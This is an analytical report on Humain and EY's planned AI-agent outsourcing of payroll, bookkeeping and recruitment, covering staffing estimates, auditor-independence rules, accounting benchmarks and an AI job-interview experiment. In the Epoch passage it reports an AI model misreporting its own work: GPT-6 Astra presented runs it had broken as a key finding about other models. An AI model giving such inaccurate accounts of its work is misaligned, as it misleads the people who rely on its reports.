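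Humain has not said how many people the payroll covers. The Org's *HUMAIN*, an undated entry in an online company directory, gives a range of 501 to 1,000 employees. If 11 people each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about 1.8 hours per employee at the top of the range and 3.5 hours at the bottom. Either is a very long time to spend on a payslip like the engineer's, in a country with no income tax on wages. Most likely the team also did other work or was still setting up its systems. One person would have between 10 and 19 minutes per employee, which seems manageable for a workforce mostly on fixed salaries, and ordinary payroll software might save a company much of the same time.

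The count may also leave out people who moved to other jobs. According to Ali, Humain dropped its outside ERP systems, the software that large companies use to run accounts, staff and purchasing together. It wrote its own human resources and payroll tools using AI that generates code, and retrained administrators as product managers. If some of the 11 now maintain the payroll software, the company still pays them for payroll work under another title. A fair comparison would count their hours and the cost of building the tools.

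Humain does not appear to have published an error record, such as the number of wrong payslips, late payments or corrections. Humain launched in May 2025, so it had run five monthly payrolls at most when Amin first described the system at the summit in September. Amin spoke about payroll again at a PIF forum in 2026, where he also said that Humain had saved about 65 hours of manual work on business travel. Zawya reports even higher returns from payroll but gives no figure, and does not say over what period Humain saved the 65 hours.

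The ratio therefore covers only the people's time in the earlier cost formula, not the uncaught errors, which made the biggest difference in the invoice example. Cutting a team to one person may even make such errors more likely. That person would both review the agent's exceptions and release the payments, and nobody else would know the payroll well enough to notice a mistake or take over during an illness.

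### An outside client's payroll

Humain chose an unusually easy route because, as a new company, it could design its records, rules and software together. Clients can take the same route by moving onto Humain's own systems of record, or they can connect HUMAIN ONE to their existing systems. The plan with EY seems to favour connecting, so Humain's payroll is evidence for a route that many outsourcing clients may not take.

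Old systems can be a serious obstacle. Amin told Ali that one customer ran 2,981 separate applications at a cost of $2.5 billion a year. He was arguing for replacing them, but the example also shows how many places an agent might have to search for the right figure. Bryan Ma, the analyst at IDC, thought that running a whole company on agents without ERP would be a fascinating change, but warned that products such as Workday and SAP are not straightforward to replace. A provider that connects to these products instead of replacing them avoids that problem, but has to keep the connections working whenever the client or the software company changes something.

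Many clients also probably have more pay rules than Humain does. A hospital pays for night shifts and on-call hours, and a construction company may have site allowances and workers who move between several legal entities during the month. A retailer has to account for commissions and returned goods. Each rule needs data from another system, and people often enter that data late.

A hypothetical example shows how much the exception rate could change staffing. Suppose a client has 5,000 employees and a person needs 25 minutes to settle each exception. If the agents pass on 3% of payslips, the 150 exceptions take about 63 hours a month, which one person could easily handle. If they pass on 20%, the 1,000 exceptions take about 417 hours, or nearly three people working full time. These hours would also tend to fall in the few days between the cut-off and payday, so the provider might need many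 more people for a short time. A headcount from Humain's payroll cannot be used to predict which exception rate a client would have.

A client can check the agents' work with a parallel run, in which the old payroll continues to pay people while the agents calculate the same month separately. The client then compares every payslip and investigates each difference, including those where the old system was wrong. Two or three months would show the exception rate fairly well. Ideally, one of them would include annual bonuses or a change in contribution rates, because a quiet month mostly repeats the one before it.

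### Sales channels and customers

Humain has announced several ways to sell HUMAIN ONE but has said far less about who uses it. On the day of the launch, Maccioni and Ramadan (2025) reported in *Saudi AI firm Humain deploys Humain One product across government* that Amin said the product was already in use across the Saudi government and in pilots at three PIF entities. Their short report does not include the names of the agencies or companies, the number of users, or what they used the product for. The launch release does not mention a government deployment, which is odd if the deployment was large.

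In April 2026 Humain partnered with Turing, an American AI company, on a marketplace where developers can publish agents and companies can deploy them, according to Arab News' *Dawn of a new AI economy with enterprise agent marketplace* (2026). Humain had already announced such a marketplace in its launch release.

The next month, HUMAIN (2026) announced that the platform would become available worldwide through the marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The release lists parts that were mostly absent from the launch a few months earlier: a quality-assurance engine called HUMAIN Guardian, a security tool called HUMAIN Eye, a data system and a toolkit for building agents. Guardian and Eye could help with payroll, since they are supposed to test agents and detect risks. But the list omits the agents for leave, expenses and payroll, so a company could buy HUMAIN ONE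 on AWS to build its own software and never use it for office administration.

HUMAIN (2026) announced an expanded collaboration with Microsoft on 31 August. According to The Datatech Times' *Microsoft and HUMAIN launch AI productivity bundle for MEA enterprises* (2026), the two companies plan to sell HUMAIN ONE together with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, on Microsoft's cloud. They are aiming for one million business users in the Middle East and Africa. Even if they reach that number, it will be hard to tell how many people use HUMAIN ONE, because a company might buy the bundle only for Copilot.

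| Use or sales channel | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's own payroll | September 2025 | In use, according to Humain; no published error rate |
| Saudi government | October 2025 | In use, according to Amin; agencies not named |
| Three PIF entities | October 2025 | Pilots, according to Amin; entities not named |
| Agent marketplace with Turing | April 2026 | Partnership; sales not public |
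| AWS Marketplace | May 2026 | Planned when announced |
| Bundle with Microsoft 365 Copilot | August 2026 | Planned; target of one million users |

Humain does not appear to have publicly named a paying customer, and no customer seems to have published results from before and after it adopted the platform. Some of Humain's larger figures are about its computing business instead. Amin told Martin that Humain sells all its data-centre capacity before deploying it. Ali reports that Humain's computing cluster served traffic from more than 135 countries, with only 3% of usage from Saudi Arabia. That suggests demand for running AI models on Humain's machines, which developers abroad can rent without any involvement in Saudi payroll.

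## EY's AI tools and the rules on auditor independence

Humain has some experience running payroll with agents, but the planned service would depend heavily on EY's AI tools and staff for tax and accounting. As an audit firm, EY must follow independence rules that partly determine how many clients can use those tools and staff.

### What EY's tools do

In its 2025 announcement with Humain, EY described its tools in about a line each. AI Tax Factory automates tax and zakat filings. Skills Foundry supports staff training. Competitive Edge and the Transaction Diligence AI Agents help companies that buy or sell other companies with strategy, due diligence and valuation.

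The Virtual Internal Auditor appears to be meant for internal audit work. Internal auditors work for the company they audit and check whether its controls are effective, for example whether procurement reviewed every invoice above $25,000. Software could presumably check every such invoice instead of a sample, but EY does not explain how its tool works.

EY calls the tools "proven" but names no clients and gives no user numbers or results. Outsiders cannot tell how many returns AI Tax Factory has filed. A buyer could ask for that number and for the share of filings the tax authority later corrected.

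EY has published more about the agents in its own audits. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building them into EY Canvas, its global audit platform. The platform serves 130,000 staff on 160,000 audit engagements, over 10,000 of them in the Middle East and North Africa. It processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, an average of almost 9 million per engagement.

These figures describe the size of the platform. EY mentions "extensive and successful testing and piloting" but gives no measured results, such as hours saved or errors found. The agents do not yet support every stage of an audit, but EY expects them to by 2028.

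The audit agents are also weak evidence that the outsourcing service will work. They run on Microsoft's technology, and EY's announcement does not mention HUMAIN ONE or ALLAM. They help auditors check books that somebody else has kept. Both jobs involve comparing invoices with orders, but auditors look for errors large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The outsourcing service would have to pay a supplier the right amount even if the bill were only $400 and too small to matter in an audit.

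### Why an auditor may not keep the books

A company's external auditor gives shareholders and lenders an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. Suppose the 40 office chairs from the earlier example cost $8,000, and the company's policy is to spread the cost of furniture over eight years, so the correct expense for the first year is $1,000. If an agent books the whole invoice as an expense in the first year, that year's profit is $7,000 too low. An auditor from another firm who finds the mistake can simply report it. If EY's tools made the mistake, EY's auditors would have to report an error by their own firm, and perhaps expose the firm to a claim from the client.

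Accountants call this a self-review threat. Most auditors might well report the mistake anyway, but shareholders could not be sure they would. AI may also lead an audit to confirm an error, if the bookkeeping agent and the audit agent draw on the same EY guidance and both apply the same wrong rule.

The rules are in an international code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The accountancy body ACCA reproduces the 2025 edition in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The IESBA code counts payroll as bookkeeping and is strictest for "public interest entities", which include listed companies and usually banks and insurers. An audit firm may not provide any bookkeeping to a public interest entity that it audits, however small the job.

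For other audit clients, the firm may do bookkeeping that is "routine or mechanical", provided it deals with any remaining threat to its independence. The work must require little or no professional judgment, and the client must already have made any judgments involved. Calculating payroll qualifies if the client supplies the data and approves and makes the payments. Recording an electricity bill qualifies if the client has chosen or approved the ledger account.

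The same test applies to automated services, and one factor is whether the technology relies on the audit firm's expertise or judgment. This is awkward for EY, because it is supposed to bring expertise to the service. The more an agent relies on EY's knowledge to make decisions, the harder it is to call the agent's work mechanical.

An agent that picks the ledger account for the chairs would probably fail the test unless the client approves the choice. If approval took a minute per invoice at $18 an hour, it would add 30 cents to the $1.90 cost of the agent-run process in the invented example. The total of $2.20 would still be below the $2.40 for a clerk with a reading tool, but the saving would shrink from 50 cents to 20 cents. The client might save time by approving standing rules, such as one that sends all office chairs to the furniture account.

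### Three possible clients

The code's effect depends on who audits the client and who owns it. The table uses three invented companies: a private hospital that is neither an EY audit client nor tied to one, a listed retailer that EY audits, and a trucking company belonging to a listed group that EY audits.

| Service with EY's involvement | Hospital | Listed retailer | Trucking company |
|---|---|---|---|
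| Payroll and bookkeeping | Open | Barred | Barred |
| Tax calculations for the accounts | Open | Barred | Barred |
| Internal audit, IT systems, valuations | Open | Barred if EY might later audit the results | Barred if EY might later audit the results |
| Recruitment | Open | Restricted; no directors or officers | Restricted; no directors or officers |
| Clerical forms and deadlines | Open | Usually open, with the board's consent | Usually open, with the parent board's consent |
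| Customer support | Open | Case by case, with the board's consent | Case by case, with the parent board's consent |

The hospital can buy the whole service, but it loses some freedom to choose EY as its auditor later, because EY would start from opening balances that its own tools helped produce. EY also has to repeat its check of the hospital's owners and subsidiaries whenever one of them changes ownership or appoints a new auditor.

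Almost all finance outsourcing services are off limits to the retailer. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, bans bookkeeping and calculations of current and deferred tax outright in its *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, which covers public interest entities. It also bans internal audit, IT systems and corporate finance services where they might create a self-review threat. These bans would rule out at least part of what AI Tax Factory does, if zakat counts as a tax for this purpose, and probably most uses of the Virtual Internal Auditor. IESBA's *High Level Summary of Prohibitions* (2019) also bars an audit firm from negotiating for the client in recruitment.

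EY could still prepare statutory forms for the retailer's approval, submit them and track deadlines. The retailer's board, or whoever else oversees its management, would have to agree in advance to each service or to a general policy. Customer support is harder to classify because answering questions about opening hours is harmless, but an agent that grants refunds changes the sales figures EY will later audit.

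EY could not avoid the ban by lending its accountants to the retailer either. Under ACCA's text, an audit firm may lend staff to an audit client only for a short period and under the client's direction, and the staff may not do work that the firm itself is barred from doing. An outsourcing contract usually runs for years, which is longer than this exception allows.

The trucking company is in much the same position as the retailer, even if another firm audits its own accounts, because its figures are included in the group accounts on which EY gives an opinion. The one narrow exception is that EY may prepare the trucking company's own annual statements after the group's audit report is issued, as long as the statements are based on information the client has approved and will not be used in later group accounts. EY still may not prepare the underlying records.

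The code has looser rules for an audited company's parent and sister companies. Suppose EY audits one subsidiary of a holding company, and a sister company wants EY to run its payroll. EY may take the job if it does not audit the sister company, takes on no management role at the audited company, creates no self-review threat and addresses any other threats to its independence. The job could qualify if the payroll costs never reach the audited company's books. If the sister company charges the audited company for shared staff, part of the payroll ends up in accounts that EY audits, and the exception may no longer apply.

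This exception is important in Saudi Arabia because PIF owns stakes in so many companies. Without it, auditing just one PIF company could bar EY from offering the service to a large part of the state's holdings.

### When Humain signs the contract

Even if Humain signs the contracts, EY's audit clients may be unable to use the whole service. The code now covers cases in which an audit firm sells or licenses technology to another company that uses it to serve the firm's audit clients. Depending on the facts, the same limits apply as if the audit firm had provided the service directly. The 2025 edition does not list these provisions among the changes yet to take effect.

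For example, EY might license AI Tax Factory to Humain, which then uses it to calculate the listed retailer's zakat. EY's auditors would have to check a figure that EY's software had produced. The self-review threat is the same whether the retailer's contract is with Humain or EY.

Humain could serve the retailer without EY's tools or staff, so it should decide early whether EY's parts of the service will be separable. If a single agent mixes EY's tax rules with Humain's software, Humain can't easily remove those rules for one client. If the rules are in a separate module, Humain can replace that module with another firm's, but it then has to maintain and test two versions.

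The code also bars an audit firm from having a "close business relationship" with an audit client unless any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. Its examples of such relationships include developing a product together that one or both sell, and marketing a package under both names. The plan announced in October closely fits the first example and may fit the second once the service is on sale.

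The planned service would breach the rules only if Humain were EY's audit client and the service were significant to either company. An auditor can usually buy from an audit client on normal commercial terms. EY could therefore audit Humain while renting computing from it, but could hardly audit Humain while building a major new business with it.

### Who audits the companies involved

Saudi auditors already work under the international code. In PIF's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025), KPMG declares itself independent under the code "that is endorsed in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia". The auditor of SAB Invest, a Saudi investment company, applies the endorsed code's rules for public interest entities. The Saudi version may contain local changes or take effect later, so EY would need to check it before relying on the details above.

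KPMG audited PIF's accounts for 2024. MEED's *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026) reports that PIF has since published audited accounts for 2025, but does not name the auditor. If KPMG is still the auditor, that helps EY, because PIF controls Humain. If EY audited PIF, the limits on business relationships would cover its work with Humain, and it could not provide payroll or bookkeeping to PIF's other subsidiaries. As PIF's auditor, KPMG would face the same restrictions if it wanted to offer a similar service.

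EY audits at least one company in PIF's portfolio, Gulf International Bank – Saudi Arabia. EY's letterhead is on the auditors' report in the bank's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, though a second firm may have signed too. PIF's *llms.txt* (2026), a plain-text guide to its website, lists the bank among the fund's holdings. As a bank, it would normally count as a public interest entity, so it could not buy payroll or bookkeeping from a service in which EY takes part. Neither Humain nor EY has named the bank as a client, so this does not show a conflict in the plan.

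The auditors of Humain and Aramco are unconfirmed, and there is no basis for saying that the partnership breaks the rules. Judging by normal practice, EY very probably doesn't audit Humain, because large audit firms check for such conflicts before they announce a partnership. Aramco's auditor matters mainly for sales. If EY audits Aramco, it couldn't provide payroll or bookkeeping to Aramco or its subsidiaries, even as a trial in one subsidiary. Aramco's 49% stake in Humain could also make Humain too closely related to an audit client.

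### What it costs to follow the rules

EY can reasonably reply that audit firms have sold other services for decades and know how to stay within the code. For unlisted audit clients, the code's suggested safeguards include using staff from outside the audit team or having an uninvolved colleague review the work. These cost little, but they help only where the work is routine.

EY cannot keep the books of a listed company or bank that it audits, whatever safeguards it puts in place. The ban covers the whole EY network, so another EY firm cannot do the work either. EY can only turn such clients away from the outsourcing service, leave them to Humain, or give up the audit.

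How much of the market EY loses to these rules depends on how many Saudi companies it audits, which is hard to establish from outside. PIF counts more than 90 portfolio companies. If EY audited a quarter of them, a share chosen only for illustration, about 23 companies and their subsidiaries could not use EY for payroll or bookkeeping. Large companies with many staff and invoices are the most attractive outsourcing clients, but they are also the most likely to be listed and to use a large audit firm. Accenture does not audit companies, so it does not face this restriction.

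EY will rarely want to give up an audit for a share of Humain's fees. In the earlier example, a client paid Humain $2 million a year and EY received $400,000 of it. If EY charged the same client $1 million for its audit, the switch would reduce EY's revenue by $600,000 a year. The code also forbids EY from evaluating or paying senior audit partners based on their success in selling other services to their own audit clients. EY's 10,000 audit engagements in the region are therefore a less useful sales channel than they appear.

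Audit work may also be the safer income. In February 2025, PIF barred PwC from winning new advisory contracts with the fund and its subsidiaries for a year. The ban did not apply to PwC's audit business, according to MEED's *PIF bans PwC advisory for one year* (2025). PIF lifted it in January 2026 (Martin, *Saudi PIF ends PwC consultancy ban*, 2026). PIF gave no public reason for the ban, and nothing suggests that independence was the issue. But it shows that one owner can suddenly close a large part of the Saudi market to an adviser, and an EY partner might consider that risk before giving up an audit for a share of an outsourcing contract.

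Some clients may also become ineligible for the service. If EY audits an unlisted company and also runs its routine payroll, EY has to stop the payroll work before the company lists, or as soon as practicable afterwards. The company may need another firm to redo some of the work. A client that plans to go public should settle in its contract who will take over the payroll and how quickly.

Humain plans to go public in 2029 and will need an independent auditor for the listing. EY cannot take that job as long as the outsourcing service is significant to either partner, so it may miss out on one of the more valuable new audits in Saudi Arabia.

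## How well AI keeps the books

A hospital with no audit ties to EY could hand its bookkeeping to the planned service, but it would first want to know how much of that work AI agents can do reliably. Accountants who use AI serve more clients and finish the monthly accounts sooner, but agents that work alone on monthly accounts rarely get a whole task right.

### Accountants who use AI

Much of a bookkeeper's month leads up to the close, when the accountant completes the month's records and reports the results. The accountant posts the last invoices and payments, then adds accruals, which are costs from that month not yet billed. The accountant then does the reconciliation, comparing a balance in the books with another record, such as a bank statement.

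*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studies how generative AI changes this work, using data from a partner company that sells accounting software. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025). The survey ran in November 2024 and March 2025, so the accountants were using much older models than today's.

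The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes findings that AI users supported 55% more clients a week than non-users. Extensive users also spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week.

The 3.5 hours is too little time to explain how many more clients AI users had. An accountant who spent it all on new clients could take on about 10% more, and AI users seem to have spent much of it talking to clients and checking quality. AI may have sped up other tasks as well, but AI users also logged more billable hours, and firms with many clients may be more likely to buy such tools.

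AI users also closed the books 7.5 days sooner. The paper describes this as closing "almost immediately after month-end", which is misleading because they still took about two weeks. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, the time fell from 21.6 days to 14.1, a cut of 35%. That is still a large gain for a manager waiting for last month's results.

The evidence on quality is weaker. AI users' ledgers had 12% more accounts; for example, a firm might record bonuses and benefits separately instead of under payroll. More detail makes a report more useful if the entries are right, but software that spread costs across the wrong accounts would also increase the number of accounts.

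All these figures are correlations. In the registration for their planned experiment, Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms chose whether to use AI. A well-organised firm might adopt AI early but would have closed its books early without it. The experiment was meant to solve this by randomly assigning accountants to work with or without AI, with 50 in each group. In a pilot, participants who got AI sorted transactions into accounts faster and more accurately than those who did not. This is causal evidence that AI helps with sorting transactions, but it does not establish that AI caused the 55% or the 7.5 days.

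More experienced accountants used AI slightly more for categorising transactions (6% more per standard deviation of experience) and slightly less for accruals (3% less). They also stepped in when the software showed low confidence. Murray reports that junior staff were more likely to accept answers the software had flagged as uncertain, and that they gained less from AI. In any service that relies on people to handle exceptions, a flag prevents an error only if the person who sees it knows what to look for.

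### How one error spreads through a ledger

AccountingBench, a test that the New York company Penrose published in 2025, had AI models close a real software company's books month after month without an accountant, using a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the business had millions of dollars in revenue and that a certified accountant's figures served as the baseline. Small early errors carried over into later months and grew. The scores are outdated because the models are several generations old, but the way the errors grew has more to do with bookkeeping than with any particular model.

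Each month's books start from the previous month's balances. Suppose a company owes a bank $120,000 at the start of January. Every month it repays $2,000 of the loan plus 0.5% interest on what it still owes. January's payment is $2,600, of which $600 is interest, but the AI agent records the whole $2,600 as interest. In February the agent looks up how it recorded the last payment to the same bank and records the new one the same way.

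| Month | Payment, all recorded as interest | True interest | Loan in the books | Loan on the bank's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2,600 | $600 | $120,000 | $118,000 |
| February | $2,590 | $590 | $120,000 | $116,000 |
| March | $2,580 | $580 | $120,000 | $114,000 |
| June | $2,550 | $550 | $120,000 | $108,000 |

The books understate profit by $2,000 each month. By the end of June, they understate the half-year's profit by $12,000 and overstate the debt by the same amount. A manager who budgets from these accounts will plan for interest the company does not owe.

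Reconciling the loan account with the lender's statement of what the company still owes would reveal the mistake. Reconciling the cash account with the bank statement would miss it, because every payment left the bank on the right day and in the right amount. Comparing each month with the last would also miss it, as it would miss a repeated payroll error. At the end of January, the loan account and the lender's statement differ by $2,000, and one entry would fix the mistake. By June, the company may have to correct six months of reports, some of which its lender or owners have already read.

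Some errors cancel out over time instead of growing. If an agent books the office chairs from the earlier example as a single year's expense, profit is $7,000 too low that year and $1,000 too high in each of the next seven. Total profit over the eight years is correct, even though each year's figure is wrong.

Agents can reconcile accounts themselves, with mixed results. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* covers a test by DualEntry, which sells specialised accounting AI and so benefits when general models do badly. On bank reconciliation, models that were good at arithmetic tended to score above 90%. Others failed badly because they invented steps or left out deposits that had not yet reached the bank.

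A correct reconciliation can also miss an error. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about a law firm that had paid $23,500 in fees to contract attorneys on a client's case. The firm had recorded the fees as an expense, but should have recorded them as an asset, in an account for costs it advances to clients. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, compared that account's balance in two records, found zero in both, and reported that they matched and that the ledger needed no adjustment. The balances matched because the firm had never recorded the fees in that account. The model had found the relevant bills but never opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover.

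The bank's statement in the loan example is useful because the bank prepares it without looking at the company's books. If the agent draws up a repayment schedule from its own entries, the schedule will always agree with them, even if they are wrong. A client could ask the provider which outside record it uses to check each important balance.

### Agents alone in 2026

The law firm's case comes from the test that is closest to a newer version of AccountingBench. Mercor, an AI data company, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software. Its 160 tasks are set at ten invented companies, each at a single month-end, so it can't measure how errors pile up over a year. Accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks. For each task, a model has to find about seven or eight files in the company's records and then, for example, reconcile two accounts or calculate an accrual.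 Nine models tried each task eight times.

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of grading criteria met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight tries | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully right in all eight tries | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The last figure is a bad sign for unattended bookkeeping, though it is probably too low. Another AI model graded the answers, and it recognised 97.4% of the criteria that human experts considered met. Tasks have almost 14 criteria on average, so if the grader's mistakes are random, it would mark a flawless answer as fully right only about 70% of the time, and eight flawless answers in a row much less often. A more reliable result is that no model fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks in any attempt. The models made 72 attempts at each task in total, so grading mistakes can't explain much of that result.

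The tasks are also harder than a bookkeeper's usual work. Mercor chose them partly because three earlier models had scored poorly on them, so 56.4% is not an estimate of how much ordinary accounting AI can do. Mercor also left out tasks that require help from a person. The models couldn't ask anyone about the law firm's fees, whereas an unsure human accountant could have asked a partner.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures from the three best models and found that none involved misuse of the software tools. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In such a case, the entry is unauthorised even if the arithmetic is correct.

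This limits what better engineering around the model can do. Ordinary program checks probably made Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system much more accurate, but a rule that recognises whether a donor has given permission is much harder to write. When Mercor ran eight of the models in a more elaborate set-up modelled on Ramp's, the average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

Spending more on the model also had mixed effects. With a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 used $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25, but their scores were within four points of each other. A provider could reasonably choose the cheaper model and spend the $27 difference per task on review. That would pay for an hour and a half of a clerk's time at $18 an hour, though a clerk might also have missed the donor problem.

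Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests newer models on tax work, which EY is supposed to bring to the service. It has 50 assignments based on the work of tax professionals. To pass, a model must meet at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so 10.8% of the time. In one assignment, an industrial silo company assumed it operated only in Alabama, but a dispatch log showed its crews working in five states. An agent has to notice that and work out which other states' taxes may apply. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it benefits from showing gaps, and the test doesn't directly cover zakat or Saudi tax. But the same kind of problem would arise if a Riyadh company forgot to mention a branch abroad.

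### Research tasks and ledger work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

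The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round in October, which illustrates a score of 65%. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little space for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

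Unlike planning an experiment, coding an invoice usually has one right answer, and the accountant can use last month's entries as a guide. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, so they would probably do better on routine ledger work than on Epoch's research. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

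The resemblance is closer at the end of the month, when an accountant explains why costs differ from the budget. An agent could report a welcome fall in cleaning costs when the cleaning company's invoice was late, much like mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery. Hong also found that models tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. Both tendencies would be a problem if a provider used a second copy of the same model to check the first.

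### How many people a service must keep

The two kinds of evidence are consistent when broken down by task. Experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals. In Mercor's test, schedules and accruals were the hardest category. Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0% on them, compared with 59.4% on reconciliation. The accountants gained because they could choose which tasks to hand over and could correct the results. The models in Mercor's test had no accountant to select suitable tasks for them or correct their work, and a task counted as fully right only if every item was right.

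Suppose a hypothetical provider has ten accountants who keep the books of 100 clients. If AI caused the whole 55% gain, the provider would need seven accountants for the same clients. If the only gain were the 3.5 hours saved on data entry, it would still need nine or ten. These estimates are based on software that helped people in 2024 and 2025. Today's agents should do better, especially for small clients with simple accounts.

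How much AI reduces staffing depends on how long people spend reviewing its work. Suppose agents do all the first drafts, a person needs three hours to check each client's monthly close, and half the closes contain mistakes that take five more hours to fix. For 100 clients, that comes to 550 hours a month, or about three and a half full-time people. But closes arrive together. If every client wants its accounts within ten working days, each person has only 80 hours, and the provider needs seven people again. It could stagger the deadlines or find other work for the same staff in the second half of the month.

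Cutting staff will not reduce the wage bill in proportion if those who remain have to be more senior. Going from ten accountants to seven saves nothing if average pay rises by 43%, and the evidence on junior staff suggests that a provider should not leave review to its lowest-paid employees. The provider also needs a way to train future reviewers, who may never have closed a set of books without AI.

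## Customer support and job interviews already handed to AI

Call centres and job interviews are useful for judging Humain and EY's plan because they have the longest record of being handed to AI, and researchers have measured the results on real customers and applicants. The announcement, as CairoScene reports it, names neither among the work the service will start with. Recruitment was on the list of functions that EY published with Humain in 2025, but customer support was not.

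### An experiment with 67,000 job applications

PSG Global Solutions recruits staff for other companies and belongs to Teleperformance, a large call centre operator. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment in which PSG randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. From March to June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines paying about $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, 40,103 went to the AI agent, 13,557 to human recruiters and 13,396 to the group that could choose.

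The agent and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as shift work, commuting and previous jobs. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants who finished the interview took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

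| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and stayed at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Stayed at least a month, as a share of those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three rows are shares of all applications in each group. They correspond to gains of 12% in offers, 18% in job starts and 17% in one-month retention. In the last row, calculated from the paper's counts, people who started work after an AI interview left at the same rate as everyone else. The retention gain therefore comes from more people starting the job, not from the AI choosing people who were more likely to stay. A month is a short time in an industry where, by some estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year.

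These results surprised PSG's recruiters. In a survey after the experiment, 61% of them expected the AI's interviews to be lower quality, and 48% expected its hires to stay less often.

### Why the AI's applicants got more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the agent collecting more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants also gave the agent more of the kinds of answers that tended to precede an offer in interviews with recruiters.

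Recruiters also ended more interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. They did so in about 25% of their interviews, compared with about 7% for the AI agent. An applicant whom a recruiter would have dismissed after two minutes could therefore finish an AI interview, take the test and perhaps get an offer for a different opening. This might explain part of the gain even if the AI is no better at asking questions.

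Recruiters may also have been kinder to people they had not interviewed themselves. Among applicants who came to an office, where score records are most complete, recruiters gave AI interviews an average of 2.01 out of 3 and their own interviews 1.90, even though the AI group had done slightly worse on the English test. If recruiters had lowered their standards by much, the extra hires should have been weaker, but a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), found no decline in the productivity of hired workers. The exact cause may not matter much to PSG, but it should matter to a company that wants to copy the result, because that company could get some of the same benefit by telling its human interviewers to stop hanging up early.

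The study has good safeguards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis. But PSG supplied the data, Google Cloud gave funding and technical support, and Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist in August 2025, after the study ended.

### What applicants chose

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, including 82% of those who applied remotely and 69% of those who walked into an office. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the agent could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. The procedure may also have raised the AI's share a little, because the agent phoned remote applicants who did not answer the invitation in time, explained how it worked and then asked whom they preferred.

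Applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored lower on both tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. The gap is modest, but it means a company that offers the choice should not draw conclusions from comparing the two groups' later performance.

Applicants in the AI group recommended PSG to friends about as readily as those in the human group and accepted offers at nearly the same rate, but they found the conversation less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. However, the human group's figure is based on only about 20 people, and only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it.

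In 5% of AI interviews the applicant refused to keep talking to a machine, and in 7% the system failed. At those rates, a provider that interviews 10,000 people would need another way to interview about 1,200 of them.

### Where the time and money went

Among remote applicants who eventually started work, hiring became slower overall, with the median rising from 19 days to 22, though the difference is only marginally significant. The median time from application to first contact fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days, but the median time from first contact to an offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days. Recruiters had stopped interviewing these applicants but still had to review every one, and the recordings waited in a queue.

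In the cost formula used earlier for invoices, *r* is the share of cases that an agent finishes and a person still checks. At PSG, *r* was 100%. The AI saved the 10 to 20 minutes of a full interview, but a person still checked every case, so a provider that automates only the first step should expect to move some staff to checking.

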